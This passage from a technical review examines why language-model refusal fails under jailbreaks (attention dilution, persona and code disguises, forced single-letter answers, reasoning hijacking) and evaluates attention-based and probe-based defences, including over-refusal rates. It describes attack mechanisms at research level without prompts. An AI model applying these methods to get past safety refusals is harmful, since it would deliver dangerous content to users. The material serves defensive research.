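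An attention rate measured at the last token may therefore miss the part of the process that determines whether the model refuses. If the template tokens already hold a clear signal that the request is harmful, the model can still refuse when the last token attends less to the request. If surrounding text has corrupted that signal, attention to the request at the last token may come too late to produce a refusal. The suffix experiments are consistent with this, since blocking the path from the suffix to all the template tokens defeated nearly every attack.

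Leong and colleagues did not test base models, so they can't tell whether safety fine-tuning causes the shift towards the template. If it does, the computed-attention claim would be wrong at the last token, where researchers usually test it, because safety training would reduce that token's attention to harmful words. Heads at earlier template positions might still attend to those words more.

### Long harmless contexts

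If refusal weakens purely through dilution, enough harmless text should weaken it even if nobody designed the text to do so. Safety classifiers roughly fit this pattern. When Chen and colleagues surrounded unsafe passages with encyclopedia text, attention shifted from the passages to that text, while the share on template tokens changed little. When the input contained only repeated copies of the unsafe passage, attention to it was higher at 32,000 words than at about 250. In the diluted inputs, the classifiers' preference for "unsafe" over "safe" shrank as attention to the unsafe passage fell, with a correlation of 0.65 after controlling for length.

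Most chat models do much better. In a control experiment in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) placed an explicit harmful request, word for word, inside a long context and then asked a neutral question about the material. Across 100 requests and 15 models, the replies were safe on average 100% of the time with no added context, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Eleven of the models stayed at 96% or above with 64,000 tokens.

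Attention to the request could fall severely in such a prompt. Under the earlier formula for several request tokens, a 15-token request among 64,000 other tokens needs a score gap of 8.4 to keep half of a head's attention weight, and with a gap of 6 it keeps about 9%. So either the heads that matter for refusal are extremely selective, or refusal can still happen when their attention to the request falls a lot. Information about the request might also reach the end of the prompt through intermediate tokens, as it does with chat templates.

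Gemini-3-flash was a clear exception. Its share of safe replies fell from 100% to 72% and then to 55%. Dilution is a plausible explanation, but the experiment recorded only replies, so it can't distinguish lost attention from other effects of a long context. The averages may overstate how often the models refused. Fu and colleagues counted a reply as unsafe only if it fully carried out the harmful request, so a model that missed the request would count as safe. A chat model differs from a classifier in this respect, because it usually can't give a harmful answer to a request it has missed.

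Results for AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, are less consistent. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested four agents on harmful tasks followed by random text. GPT-5's high refusal rate did not fall as the text grew longer. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% at that length according to the paper's abstract, but to half the starting rate according to its results section.

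Dilution alone would not make GPT-4.1-nano refuse more. The two models whose refusal rates changed most also became much worse at harmless tasks, with Grok 4 Fast's score falling to zero. Their refusal rates may have changed because very long inputs disrupted the models in general. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals.

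Filler can be more effective when it is part of an attack. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that harmless or even meaningless text raised attack success in Llama models about as much as harmful examples did, and sometimes more. But the prompts also contained a manipulative instruction. With an ordinary instruction, the models largely resisted until the prompt neared its maximum length. The filler may therefore have weakened the models' resistance to the manipulative instruction, but not enough to stop them refusing on its own.

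Attack success in those experiments didn't rise steadily with length either. It often rose, fell and then rose again near the maximum length. If the request's share of attention keeps shrinking as the prompt grows, dilution should produce a steadier increase.

A model can also produce the extra text itself. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) proposes that dilution explains why some reasoning models answer harmful requests after a long stretch of harmless reasoning. It reports that longer reasoning weakened the refusal signal in later layers for harmful requests, while the signal for harmless requests changed comparatively little. Dilution would produce this pattern, but the reasoning came from an attack designed to prolong it, so the content of the reasoning may have mattered as well as its length.

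## Whether the model still recognises a disguised request

A model might answer a disguised request because it fails to recognise the harm, or because it recognises the harm and answers anyway. "Recognise" here means only that the model's internal vectors separate the request from harmless ones. Attention could be responsible in either case. If the surrounding text stops attention heads from combining information from the harmful words, the model may never form an internal signal of harm. If the text disrupts only the heads that carry this signal to the end of the prompt, the signal can survive at earlier tokens even though the model answers.

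### What a probe can and cannot show

A typical probe takes the residual-stream vector $h$ at one position and computes

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

where training fits $w$ and $b$ to prompts with known labels. As with the refusal direction, training on plain harmful and harmless prompts leaves it unclear whether the probe detects harm or a coming refusal. A disguise may remove one of these signals and leave the other, so a reading of "safe" fits both failed recognition and failed refusal.

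A probe reading of "harmful" is also limited evidence that the model recognises the request, because the model may not use the information the probe finds. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports that a monitor could still read the harm signal reliably in one small model under attack, but that strengthening the signal also made the model refuse many harmless requests.

Plain requests that the model handles wrongly, such as harmless ones that it refuses, provide better evidence because whether the model refuses them doesn't match whether they are harmful. Interventions that change only the harm signal or only the refusal signal are also more informative.

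### How disguises move the signals

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied probes to seven kinds of jailbreak in five Llama and Vicuna models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. To train the probes, they had GPT-4 turn each harmful request into a harmless one on a similar subject. For example, a request about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. This made it harder for the probes to rely on subject matter. In Llama-2-7b, the probes' accuracy approached 99% from about the tenth layer onwards.

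In roughly the first ten layers, where the probes were less reliable, they classified most disguised requests as safe. In roughly the last ten layers, the result depended on the attack. Requests rewritten by fixed rules or placed in a ready-made fictional scenario still looked safe in Llama-2-7b, while some requests reworked by automated search or other language models looked harmful.

He and colleagues conclude that disguises work by making the model mistake a harmful request for a safe one. However, they probed the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces its first word. When they translated the probes' directions into vocabulary, two of the three kinds of probe gave words such as "Sure" at one end and "cannot" or "Sorry" at the other. They say this confirms that the probes detect safety, but a probe that detected only whether the model was about to refuse would give the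 same words.

In each model, they also identified the attention head that contributed most to refusal words on harmful prompts and the head that contributed most to words of agreement on harmless prompts. The table shows how successful jailbreaks affected these two heads in Llama-2-7b. A value of 1 is the head's average on the kind of prompt that normally activates it.

| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
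|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| Plain harmful | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Optimised added text | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Rewording by other models | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Fictional scenario | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Rule-based rewriting (two methods) | 0.38 and 0.48 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Templates found by search (two methods) | 0.76 and 0.28 | 0.02 and 0.07 |

When attacks used optimised text or rewording, the refusal head's output was as strong as on plain harmful requests, but the agreement head was also active. A loss of attention to harmful words therefore can't explain why this refusal head failed to prevent an answer. These two attacks look more like a competition in which agreement outweighs refusal, similar to the one Deng and colleagues found between safety and continuation heads.

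Across the five models, disguised prompts that shifted activity from the refusal head to the agreement head also tended to score as safer on the probes, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Part of this correlation results from the method, because He and colleagues chose the heads using words that came from the probes' directions.

Some replies began with a refusal and then answered the request anyway. The probes scored the prompts that led to these replies as more harmful than other prompts with similar activity in the two heads. So a signal at the end of the prompt can be strong enough to start a refusal without determining the rest of the reply.

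### Separating harm from refusal

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last chat-template token before the reply in Llama and Qwen chat models. At each position, they located one cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and another of harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes resembled.

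At the end of the instruction, harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmful cluster, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless one. At the last template token, the pattern reversed, and requests grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or answer. Some link with behaviour is unavoidable there, because the model computes the first word of its reply at that position. The result at the end of the instruction is more surprising, because an internal signal tracks whether a request is harmful even when the model's behaviour doesn't.

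The difference between harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues found that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama-2. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so they distinguished the two directions by asking models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

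The harmfulness result is good evidence, because a direction that merely promoted refusal words would have favoured "No". The refusal result is weaker, because the refusal direction may simply promote negative words, which would favour "No" whether or not the model's judgement changed. In an online discussion of the work, Zhao and colleagues accepted that the refusal direction may produce refusal words without representing a decision to refuse.

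On jailbreaks, the refusal signal fell overall, but the harm signal stayed strong for some kinds of disguise, so in those cases the model recognised the harm but failed to refuse. This suggests a different reading of the results from He and colleagues. Their probes read the last token of the prompt, so they may have detected that the model was about to answer, not that it had missed the harm.

### One jailbreak from start to finish

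A single attack can involve both failures. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced a partly successful jailbreak through Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs, which estimate how the model's interpretable features influence each other and the next word of its reply.

When someone asked plainly how to make a bomb, features for bombs and the word "make" together activated features for bomb-making. These activated features for harmful requests in general, which led to refusal. Across a wider set of prompts, features for particular harms mostly responded to ordinary text like that used in pretraining, and they activated the general harmful-request features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model about many separate harms and that fine-tuning then connects them to refusal.

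The jailbreak named the weapon only indirectly. Different parts of the model each supplied a piece of the hidden word, but the pieces came together only in the output. The model had no internal representation of the whole word when it began to reply, so it had nothing to recognise as harmful.

Even after writing the word, the model didn't refuse at once. Features for the weapon were active, but the model had not connected them with the request for instructions, apparently because its attention heads failed to combine the two. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by artificially activating a feature for making the weapon at that point. The harmful-request features then became active, and the model could refuse immediately. Artificially activating features for the weapon in general had much less effect, raising the probability of refusal to 6% at most.

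The model soon restated the request in its own words, and the features for making the weapon rose to about 80% of their level on the plain request. By this measure the model had now recognised the request, but it finished the sentence before refusing, probably because it tends to finish a sentence it has started.

Changes in attention affected whether the model refused in this case, but the graphs can't show how. They trace information through attention heads without explaining why the heads attend where they do. When the researchers switched off features that mark a new sentence, the model mostly refused directly if they held all attention weights fixed, but kept complying if they let the weights change in response. The experiment doesn't show that these changes were in attention to harmful words.

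A refusal doesn't prove that the model has understood the request either. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports preliminary results on a model that refused a request in a related disguise. Features for making a weapon contributed little to the refusal, and the model also refused a harmless question written in the same way, so it may have been reacting to the style of the disguise. The strengthened heads that Yin and colleagues found may also respond to style.

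### Refusal in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, so they can recognise a harmful request hundreds of words before they refuse it. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, researchers trained a probe to predict refusal and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In poorly aligned models, the refusal score for harmful requests rose, levelled off near that of well-aligned models, and then dropped sharply at the fixed tokens that close the chain of thought. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. Cutting the reasoning short made the drop smaller and refusals more common.

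The closing tokens are nearly the same in every reply, so information that distinguishes one request from another has to reach them through attention. The researchers measured how much each head's output changed the probe's score at those tokens, and the refusal-suppressing heads described earlier lowered it most. The earlier ablation result therefore supports the view that refusal fails in these models.

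The probe's scores during the reasoning are less conclusive. The researchers trained the probe on the last token of each sequence, so high scores midway could partly reflect text that discusses danger or illegality rather than an intention to refuse.

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, also found a drop, but at the start of the chain of thought. They compared three reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using refusal directions taken from the chat models. While the reasoning models read a harmful prompt, their refusal signal partly matched the chat models'. At the first token they wrote, it fell sharply relative to the chat models' signal, although the drop was much smaller in one pair than in the other two.

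Some of this fall is expected, because a chat model often starts a refusal with its first word, whereas these reasoning models usually start with "Okay" or "Alright", even when they later refuse. A direction that tracks refusal words should therefore give the reasoning models a lower score at that point. The intervention is stronger evidence. Making the reasoning start with a single safety-related token cut attack success on plain harmful requests from 37.4% to 4.5% in a Llama model and from 49.2% to 20.1% in a Qwen model. Both models were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means they were trained on that larger model's outputs.

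The chain of thought also helps determine whether a reasoning model complies. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, gave 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts to four models. They generated five chains of thought per prompt and five answers per chain. They compared how much compliance scores varied across all the answers to a prompt with how much they varied among answers that followed the same chain.

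If one chain always led to refusal (a score of 0) and another always led to compliance (a score of 1), the standard deviation would be 0.5 across both chains and 0 within each. In all four models, fixing the chain substantially reduced the spread of scores. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003, though this model refused most requests anyway.

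To find which sentences mattered, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept longer and longer openings of a reasoning chain and let the model rewrite the rest. They used prompts where the choice of chain made the most difference, so the results don't describe typical requests. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often settled the outcome. The average compliance score was 0.98 after one opening sentence and 0.00 after another with a very similar meaning. Both sentences named the crime, so a failure to notice it can't explain the difference. In GPT-OSS-20B, which was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, the outcome became fixed more gradually.

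All three studies included the same distilled Llama model, but each points to a different place: the first token, the first sentence or the closing tokens. These findings may describe one process, in which the opening directs the reasoning and attention heads at the closing tokens then read the result. Nobody has tested this by changing the opening and measuring the drop at the end on the same prompts.

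Refusal in reasoning models also depends less cleanly on a single direction. Removing this direction made Yamaguchi and colleagues' models more compliant, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models, and typically reduced scores on harmless reasoning tasks by 5–30%. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that changing the residual stream has less effect when the model can't rewrite its chain of thought to match. A compliant chain of thought also kept influencing the answer after the researchers stopped altering the residual stream. A reasoning model can therefore carry a tendency to refuse or comply in its chain of thought as well as in its internal vectors.

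### Refusal that fails without a disguise

An instruction about the form of an answer can prevent refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and computer security. They asked each question both with its answer options and as an open question. Llama refused about 10% of the open questions, but both models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they usually refused in open form.

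The main cause was the instruction to reply with a single letter, not the options. Epifantsev and colleagues kept the question and options the same and added only that instruction. For questions that Llama usually refused in open form, the probability that its reply would start like a refusal fell from about 0.5 to 0.05. A sentence that only introduced the question as multiple choice had much less effect. Qwen3-8B responded to the letter instruction in the same way.

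Simple dilution is an unlikely explanation, because the hazardous content was fully visible throughout and the instruction added little text. A few words could still draw a lot of attention, as in Wang and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, but Epifantsev and colleagues did not measure attention weights.

A model told to write one letter has no room to refuse in its usual words. That may be part of the explanation but can't be all of it, because the multiple-choice format also changed the model's internal state well before the output. At layer 11 of Llama, questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11–0.12 in open form and about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 or so for harmless prompts. The model settled on a letter only later, between layers 15 and 18. The difference in similarity was much smaller in Qwen.

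Epifantsev and colleagues argue that the heads that select the letter compete with refusal. When they ablated ten of these heads in Llama, the probability that the response began with a refusal rose from just under 0.01 to about 0.05, while ablating random heads from the same layers made little difference. Ablation did not restore refusal in Qwen. The effect in Llama is real but small, and the ablated heads come after layer 11, so they cannot have caused the weak refusal signal at that layer. Something earlier in the network must also respond to the instruction.

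The models clearly failed to refuse, but it is not yet clear whether they recognised the questions as harmful. They often chose the correct answer, so they had processed the question, but a model can use hazardous knowledge without representing the question as harmful. Epifantsev and colleagues didn't measure the harmfulness direction. Measuring it with and without the letter instruction would show which signal the instruction affects.

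### Why the measurements disagree

Jain and colleagues found that some disguised requests looked safe in a model's late MLP layers, while Yin and colleagues found that harm signals persisted in the middle layers. These studies used different models, layers and attacks. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) removed many of those differences by measuring three kinds of successful jailbreak in the same models, with one direction for harm and another for refusal. The table shows the results near the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

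| Disguise | Harm signal at end of instruction | Refusal signal at chat template | Both signals during reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | High | High | High |
| Assigned persona | High | Low | High |
| Rewording | Low | High | High |
| Request hidden in code | Low | Low | Moderate |

Under the persona attack, the model seems to recognise the request but fail to refuse it. When the request is hidden in code, the model seems not to recognise it at all. Rewording is harder to explain, because the refusal signal was high and the model still answered. He et al. found something similar when they tested the same rewording method on Llama-2-7b, where the refusal head stayed fully active. A strong refusal signal at the end of the prompt therefore does not always produce a refusal.

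In Llama-3.1-8B, the harm and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and separated clearly only in later layers. A signal that persists in the middle layers, like the one Yin and colleagues measured, could therefore reflect harm, refusal or both.

The signals during the reply suggest that models often recognise harmful content once they have started to produce it, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did. But by then the context contains the model's own harmful text, which may be much easier to recognise than the disguised request. Chua and colleagues also measured each category's signal at the token where it peaked, which makes late recognition look as strong as possible.

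The persona attack is the most useful case for testing the attention explanation. By the end of the instruction, attention heads had gathered enough information to produce a strong harm signal, so the surrounding text had not hidden the harm from the model. The failure came between that point and the reply. Heads at the template tokens may have missed the signal or copied opposing material from the surrounding text, or later MLP layers may not have turned the signal into refusal. Restoring only the template-token heads' attention to the tokens that hold the harm signal would show whether lost attention is the cause.

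## Defences that change attention while the model runs

If a disguise works by drawing attention away from a harmful request, restoring that attention should make the model refuse. Several defences try something like this without retraining, by changing attention weights or the outputs of attention heads while the model runs. Their success supports the attention explanation only if they block attacks by restoring attention to the harmful request.

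### Sharper attention over the prompt

Attention Sharpening, a defence from Hu and colleagues, divides attention scores by a temperature $T$ below 1 before applying softmax. It does this only for tokens in the prompt. If $s_i$ is the usual score of prompt token $i$, $a_i$ its usual attention weight and $n$ the number of prompt tokens, the new weight is

$$a_i'=\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_j\right)\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j/T}}$$

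The first factor is the total weight the head already gave to the prompt. A head that gives 0.8 of its weight to the prompt and 0.2 to the reply so far keeps that split, and only the distribution of the 0.8 across the prompt changes.

A temperature of 0.5 doubles every gap between scores. In the earlier example, a request token that scored 4 among fifty tokens scoring 1 had 0.29 of the weight, and sharpening raises this to 0.89. But if the surrounding text also contains one token that scores 5, sharpening lowers the request token's weight from 0.16 to 0.12 and raises the high-scoring token's weight from 0.44 to 0.87.

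Sharpening shifts attention towards the tokens that already score highest, so it helps when many low-scoring tokens dilute attention to the request. If Wang and colleagues are right that disguises depend more on high-scoring tokens, sharpening could often take even more attention away from the request.

Hu and colleagues tested the defence on prompts from four kinds of attack. They kept only prompts that had already succeeded, so attack success without the defence was 100%. To measure answer quality, they gave the tested model 805 ordinary instructions and had GPT-4 compare each answer with one from an older OpenAI model. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model won.

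| Model | Attack success with sharpening | Win rate without defence | Win rate with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 79.5% | 78.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | 79.1% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemma2-9B | 28% | 87.1% | 84.4% |

On average, about half the attacks still worked, and the win rate fell by 2.4 percentage points. The true benefit may be somewhat smaller, because the models' replies are partly random and some of these prompts might have failed on a second try even without the defence. Hu and colleagues also chose a temperature for each model that balanced the two measures well. Lower temperatures blocked more attacks but reduced answer quality further.

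The main attraction of sharpening is that it needs no extra passes through the model and no extra memory. Hu and colleagues compared it with two older defences that alter the prompt. Token Highlighter finds the tokens that contribute most to a jailbreak and shrinks their vectors, which requires gradients and, by their estimate, about twice the memory. SmoothLLM makes randomly altered copies of the prompt (20 in this test) and combines the model's replies.

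Token Highlighter did slightly better than sharpening on both measures, with average attack success of 48% and a win rate of 82.9%. SmoothLLM reduced attack success to 29%, but its win rate was only 66.1%. Hu and colleagues tried to match the defences on attack success, but even the weakest SmoothLLM setting they considered blocked far more attacks than sharpening did. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether SmoothLLM or sharpening has the better trade-off.

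### Two ways to stop an attack

Hu and colleagues give two reasons why sharpening might work. If attention concentrates on the harmful request, the model may recognise it and refuse. If attention concentrates on the surrounding text, the model may miss the request and fail to give a relevant harmful answer. Only the first reason supports the dilution hypothesis, since the second would show merely that a model has to attend to a request to answer it.

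Attack success can't distinguish between them, because the classifier checked only whether replies were unsafe. It would normally count both a refusal and a harmless off-topic reply as failed attacks. Sharpening could also disrupt the model more generally, since it changes attention in heads unrelated to refusal. The loss of answer quality at low temperatures fits this possibility.

Hu and colleagues report attack success and answer quality for sharpening, but not how much attention the request regained or how many replies were refusals. Measuring those last two on the same prompts would show which explanation is right.

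They did measure attention under the two older defences, using an attack that optimises text added after the request. In all four models, stronger settings raised the attention rate and lowered attack success. The dilution hypothesis predicts this, but the result is only a correlation. Both defences damage the text that makes the disguise work. Damaged text may attract less attention, which leaves more for the request, and heads may also stop copying material from it that opposes refusal. Attention to the request could therefore recover without causing the attack to fail. Researchers could test this by applying the same defences while holding attention weights at the values they had during the successful attack.

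SmoothLLM can also work in a model that has no attention to restore. Bosco and Srinivasan tested it on Falcon-Mamba, where it lowered attack success from 98.0% to 62.0% for one kind of disguise. It had much less effect on two others, lowering attack success from 81.5% to 72.0% and from 87.0% to 86.5%, and over-refusal rose from 12% to 29%. Restoring attention therefore can't be the only way the defence works, though it may still add to SmoothLLM's effect in transformers.

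### Raising attention to the request itself

Li, Jiang and Wei (2025), in *DETAM*, test the first explanation more directly, because their defence raises attention to the request rather than to whichever tokens score highest. They use a prompted language model to pick out the user's core request. They also identify the attention heads whose split of attention between the request and the surrounding text differs most across failed and successful attacks. The defence then boosts those heads' attention to the request while the model writes the first few tokens of its reply.

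The size of the boost is uncertain. Li and colleagues describe it as fivefold, but their printed formula multiplies entries of the attention mask, which are normally zero for visible tokens. The formula as printed would therefore change nothing, so their code presumably does something else.

The results are much stronger than those for sharpening. Across five kinds of attack, average attack success fell from 46.0% to 1.2% in Llama-2-7b-chat and from 81.8% to 4.0% in Vicuna-13b. These figures come from searching the replies for refusal phrases, so an off-topic reply would usually count as a successful attack. The models must therefore have produced refusal phrases in nearly every case, which is good evidence that more attention to the request can trigger refusal.

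The choice of heads mattered, but boosting random heads still gave most of the protection. One attack succeeded 96% of the time against an undefended Llama-3-8B. Boosting heads that Li and colleagues had selected in Llama-2 reduced this to 4%, and boosting random heads reduced it to 22%.

These results don't show that the disguises worked by reducing attention to the request. Raising the request's share of attention also lowers the surrounding text's share, so the defence could work by restoring attention the request had lost, by weakening the influence of text that opposes refusal, or both. Researchers could help separate these effects by keeping the request's higher attention weight while adding back what the attention heads had copied from the surrounding text.

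Boosting attention to a request can also make Llama-2 more likely to refuse harmless, undisguised requests. XSTest is a set of prompts used to measure over-refusal, including harmless requests that sound dangerous. With the defence, Llama-2's false refusals rose from 32.0% to 66.4% on XSTest, but fell from 92.3% to 85.7% on a harder set.

*Unified Defense for Large Language Models against Jailbreak and Fine-Tuning Attacks* (2025) describes a related defence that includes a step to direct attention back to harmful cues. Removing that step raised jailbreak success by at least 10% and reduced false refusals by only about 1%. Redirecting attention may therefore be useful without doubling false refusals, though the rest of the defence could also affect the balance between blocking jailbreaks and refusing harmless requests.

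### Steering the competition between heads

Head Competition Steering, which Deng and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses the opposition between safety heads and continuation heads. It compares the model's next-token predictions when the safety heads are made three times as strong with its predictions when the continuation heads are made three times as strong. It then steers the reply towards the first set and away from the second. The method takes three passes through the model for every token.

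Deng and colleagues also trained a version of each model to imitate the steered replies, using prompts from a separate dataset. This distilled version needs only one pass per token. The table gives attack success on two collections of harmful requests, followed by scores on MMLU (a broad knowledge test) and IFEval (a test of following instructions).

| Model | Defence | JailbreakBench | MaliciousInstruct | MMLU | IFEval |
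|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 26% | 58% | 47.1 | 31.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Steering with random heads | 24% | 53% | 47.1 | 28.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Steering with selected heads | 11% | 10% | 48.1 | 29.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Distilled version | 9% | 12% | 47.7 | 31.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 36% | 68% | 74.1 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Steering with random heads | 30% | 67% | 74.0 | 65.1 |
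| Qwen2.5-7B | Steering with selected heads | 9% | 7% | 71.8 | 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled version | 8% | 5% | 74.1 | 71.9 |

Steering with random heads gave little protection, so the protection depends on the heads that Deng and colleagues identified. It still lowered Qwen's IFEval score by 7.4 points, compared with 10.9 for the selected heads, so much of the loss on ordinary tasks probably comes from the steering procedure rather than the choice of heads. Distillation removed nearly all of this loss, and the distilled models had similar protection without changes to their heads at run time.

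The attack success figures may be slightly too low, because Deng and colleagues chose the steering strength using the same two collections of requests they tested on. At twice the chosen strength, attack success in Qwen rose to 18% on both collections, so more steering was not always safer. The tests covered only two models and one type of attack, and they stopped each reply after 32 tokens, so they would miss harmful content that appeared later.

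This defence provides little evidence for the dilution hypothesis. It amplifies a head's output without directly changing the head's attention weights, so a safety head could help restore refusal without giving the request more attention. The result better fits an explanation based on a balance between opposing heads.

*J-Anchor* (2026) reports a similar pattern in attacks that supply the beginning of the model's reply, the same general type that Deng and colleagues studied. As the supplied text continued, signals related to refusal weakened, but signals related to harm remained detectable. If this finding holds, a defence against these attacks mainly needs to restore refusal rather than attention to the harmful words.

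### Attackers who know the defence

Tests on existing attack prompts can make a defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker who knows about the defence can design new prompts to get around it. Hu and colleagues therefore optimised added text directly against models with Attention Sharpening. Average attack success was 42% with no defence, 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the benefit came from the more vulnerable models. At 0.2, attack success fell from 63% to 11% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 11% to 9% in Llama-3.1-8B. The temperature that gave the best protection also noticeably reduced answer quality, and they tried only one type of attack.

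Deng and colleagues report no such test for Head Competition Steering, and neither do Li and colleagues for their defence. The closest test from 2026 is in *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a different method of adjusting heads. It rescales the outputs of 20% of a model's attention heads while the model reads the prompt. A small learned function sets each head's scaling from its query vector, so the same head can become stronger on one prompt and weaker on another. The choice of heads and the scaling are learned together, and the model's own weights stay fixed.

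Obidov and colleagues tested five models of 7 to 27 billion parameters against two attacks that adapted to the defended model. One optimised text added to the prompt, and the other used a language model to rewrite the prompt in response to the defended model's replies. Averaged across models and attacks, the attack success rate was 40.8% without a defence and 14.8% with AttentionSwitch. ASGuard, an earlier defence that rescales attention heads by fixed amounts, reduced it only to 34.3%. Adding a learned vector at one layer reduced it to 20.6%, so most of AttentionSwitch's reduction can be achieved without selecting attention heads.

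The effect varies widely between models, which the averages don't show. Against the rewriting attack, AttentionSwitch lowered attack success from 52.8% to 7.7% in Vicuna-13B, but only from 28.5% to 21.7% in Llama-3.1-8B. Defences that adjust heads can therefore block some attempts to get around them, but a determined attacker still succeeds fairly often against some models.

AttentionSwitch caused a modest increase in refusals of harmless prompts. When Obidov and colleagues trained it on 30 examples, the average over-refusal rate rose from 8.6% to 10.1%. With 120 examples, it rose to 13.0%. Average MMLU scores barely changed. ASGuard was less predictable. In OpenChat-3.5, it raised over-refusal from 4.0% to 35.6% with the larger training set.

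Neither Hu and colleagues' tests of answer quality nor Deng and colleagues' tests of general ability show whether their defences make a model refuse harmless questions about dangerous subjects. Ordinary instructions and knowledge questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so a model could do well on them and still refuse many of these harmless questions. Testing both defences on XSTest would be a simple way to check.

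Sharper attention is not a reliable sign of safety either. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note that attention can be widely spread on harmless prompts and concentrated on harmful prompts in short templates or code. Their defence therefore compares the spread of attention during the reply with its spread while the model reads the end of the same prompt. If attention becomes more spread out during the reply and stays that way, the defence weakens or reverses what one layer adds to the residual stream.

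On Llama-3.1-8B, this defence lowered average success across seven kinds of attack from 61.9% to 3.0%, and over-refusal from 5.6% to 1.4%. Without the comparison to the prompt, over-refusal rose to 77.8%. On Qwen3-8B, attack success fell only from 33.3% to 31.6%. Dang and colleagues leave testing against attackers who adapt to the defence for future work.

The tests against informed attackers measured the model's replies but not its attention to the request. The attacks that still succeeded may have drawn attention away despite the defence, or they may have weakened refusal in another way while attention stayed on the request. Testing an attack optimised to keep attention on the request would distinguish between the two. If that attack still worked, restoring attention would not be enough to protect the model.

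## Defences that read internal signals or retrain the model

If a model's internal signals still mark a disguised request as harmful when the model answers it, a separate monitor can read those signals and block the reply. Developers can add such a monitor without repairing refusal or knowing why it failed. Retraining is instead meant to make refusal harder to disrupt.

### A detector built from surviving signals

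Yin and colleagues built a monitor of this kind to test whether the persistent harm signals in their models had any practical use. In a single pass over the prompt, it measures how far the output of each component (mainly attention heads) points along the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. Each measurement is expressed in standard deviations from that component's average on harmless prompts.

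The detector uses only components that respond very differently to plain harmful and harmless prompts. It averages the highest scores among them and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold. Yin and colleagues call the method training-free because it updates no weights, but they needed labelled prompts to select the components and set the threshold. In Llama-3-8B, the average covers 875 of 1,055 eligible components, so the detector draws on most of the network, not only the heads that are strengthened by disguises.

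They scored it with F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall $R$ (the share of harmful prompts that the detector flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The detector's average score across ten datasets, weighted by size, was 0.888 on Llama-3-8B but only 0.752 on Llama-2-7B, where 1 is perfect. WildGuard, a separate model trained to classify harmful text, scored 0.880.

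The detector's small lead over WildGuard comes mostly from a collection of real user conversations, where the detector scored 0.804 and WildGuard 0.707. WildGuard did better on all three collections of attack prompts, by 0.006 to 0.035. So on disguised requests, reading Llama-3's internal signals works about as well as a trained classifier.

The comparison with the models' refusals is more informative. If each refusal by Gemma-2B counts as a flag, the model scores 0.270 on one attack collection, while the detector scores 0.976 using the same model's activations. The activations therefore separate most of these prompts from harmless ones, even though the model's refusals don't. Some of this separation may come from the attacks' style, because Yin and colleagues found that parts of an attack's wording could raise the detector's score. A separate score for harmless requests written in the same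 disguises would show how much.

False alarms are a serious weakness. The detector flagged 58% of OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that safety systems often block by mistake. Llama-3-8B itself refused 67%, so a system that blocked every prompt rejected by either one would block at least 67%. The detector also needs access to the model's activations, which developers have for their own models but customers using a model over the internet usually don't.

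### Probes in deployed systems

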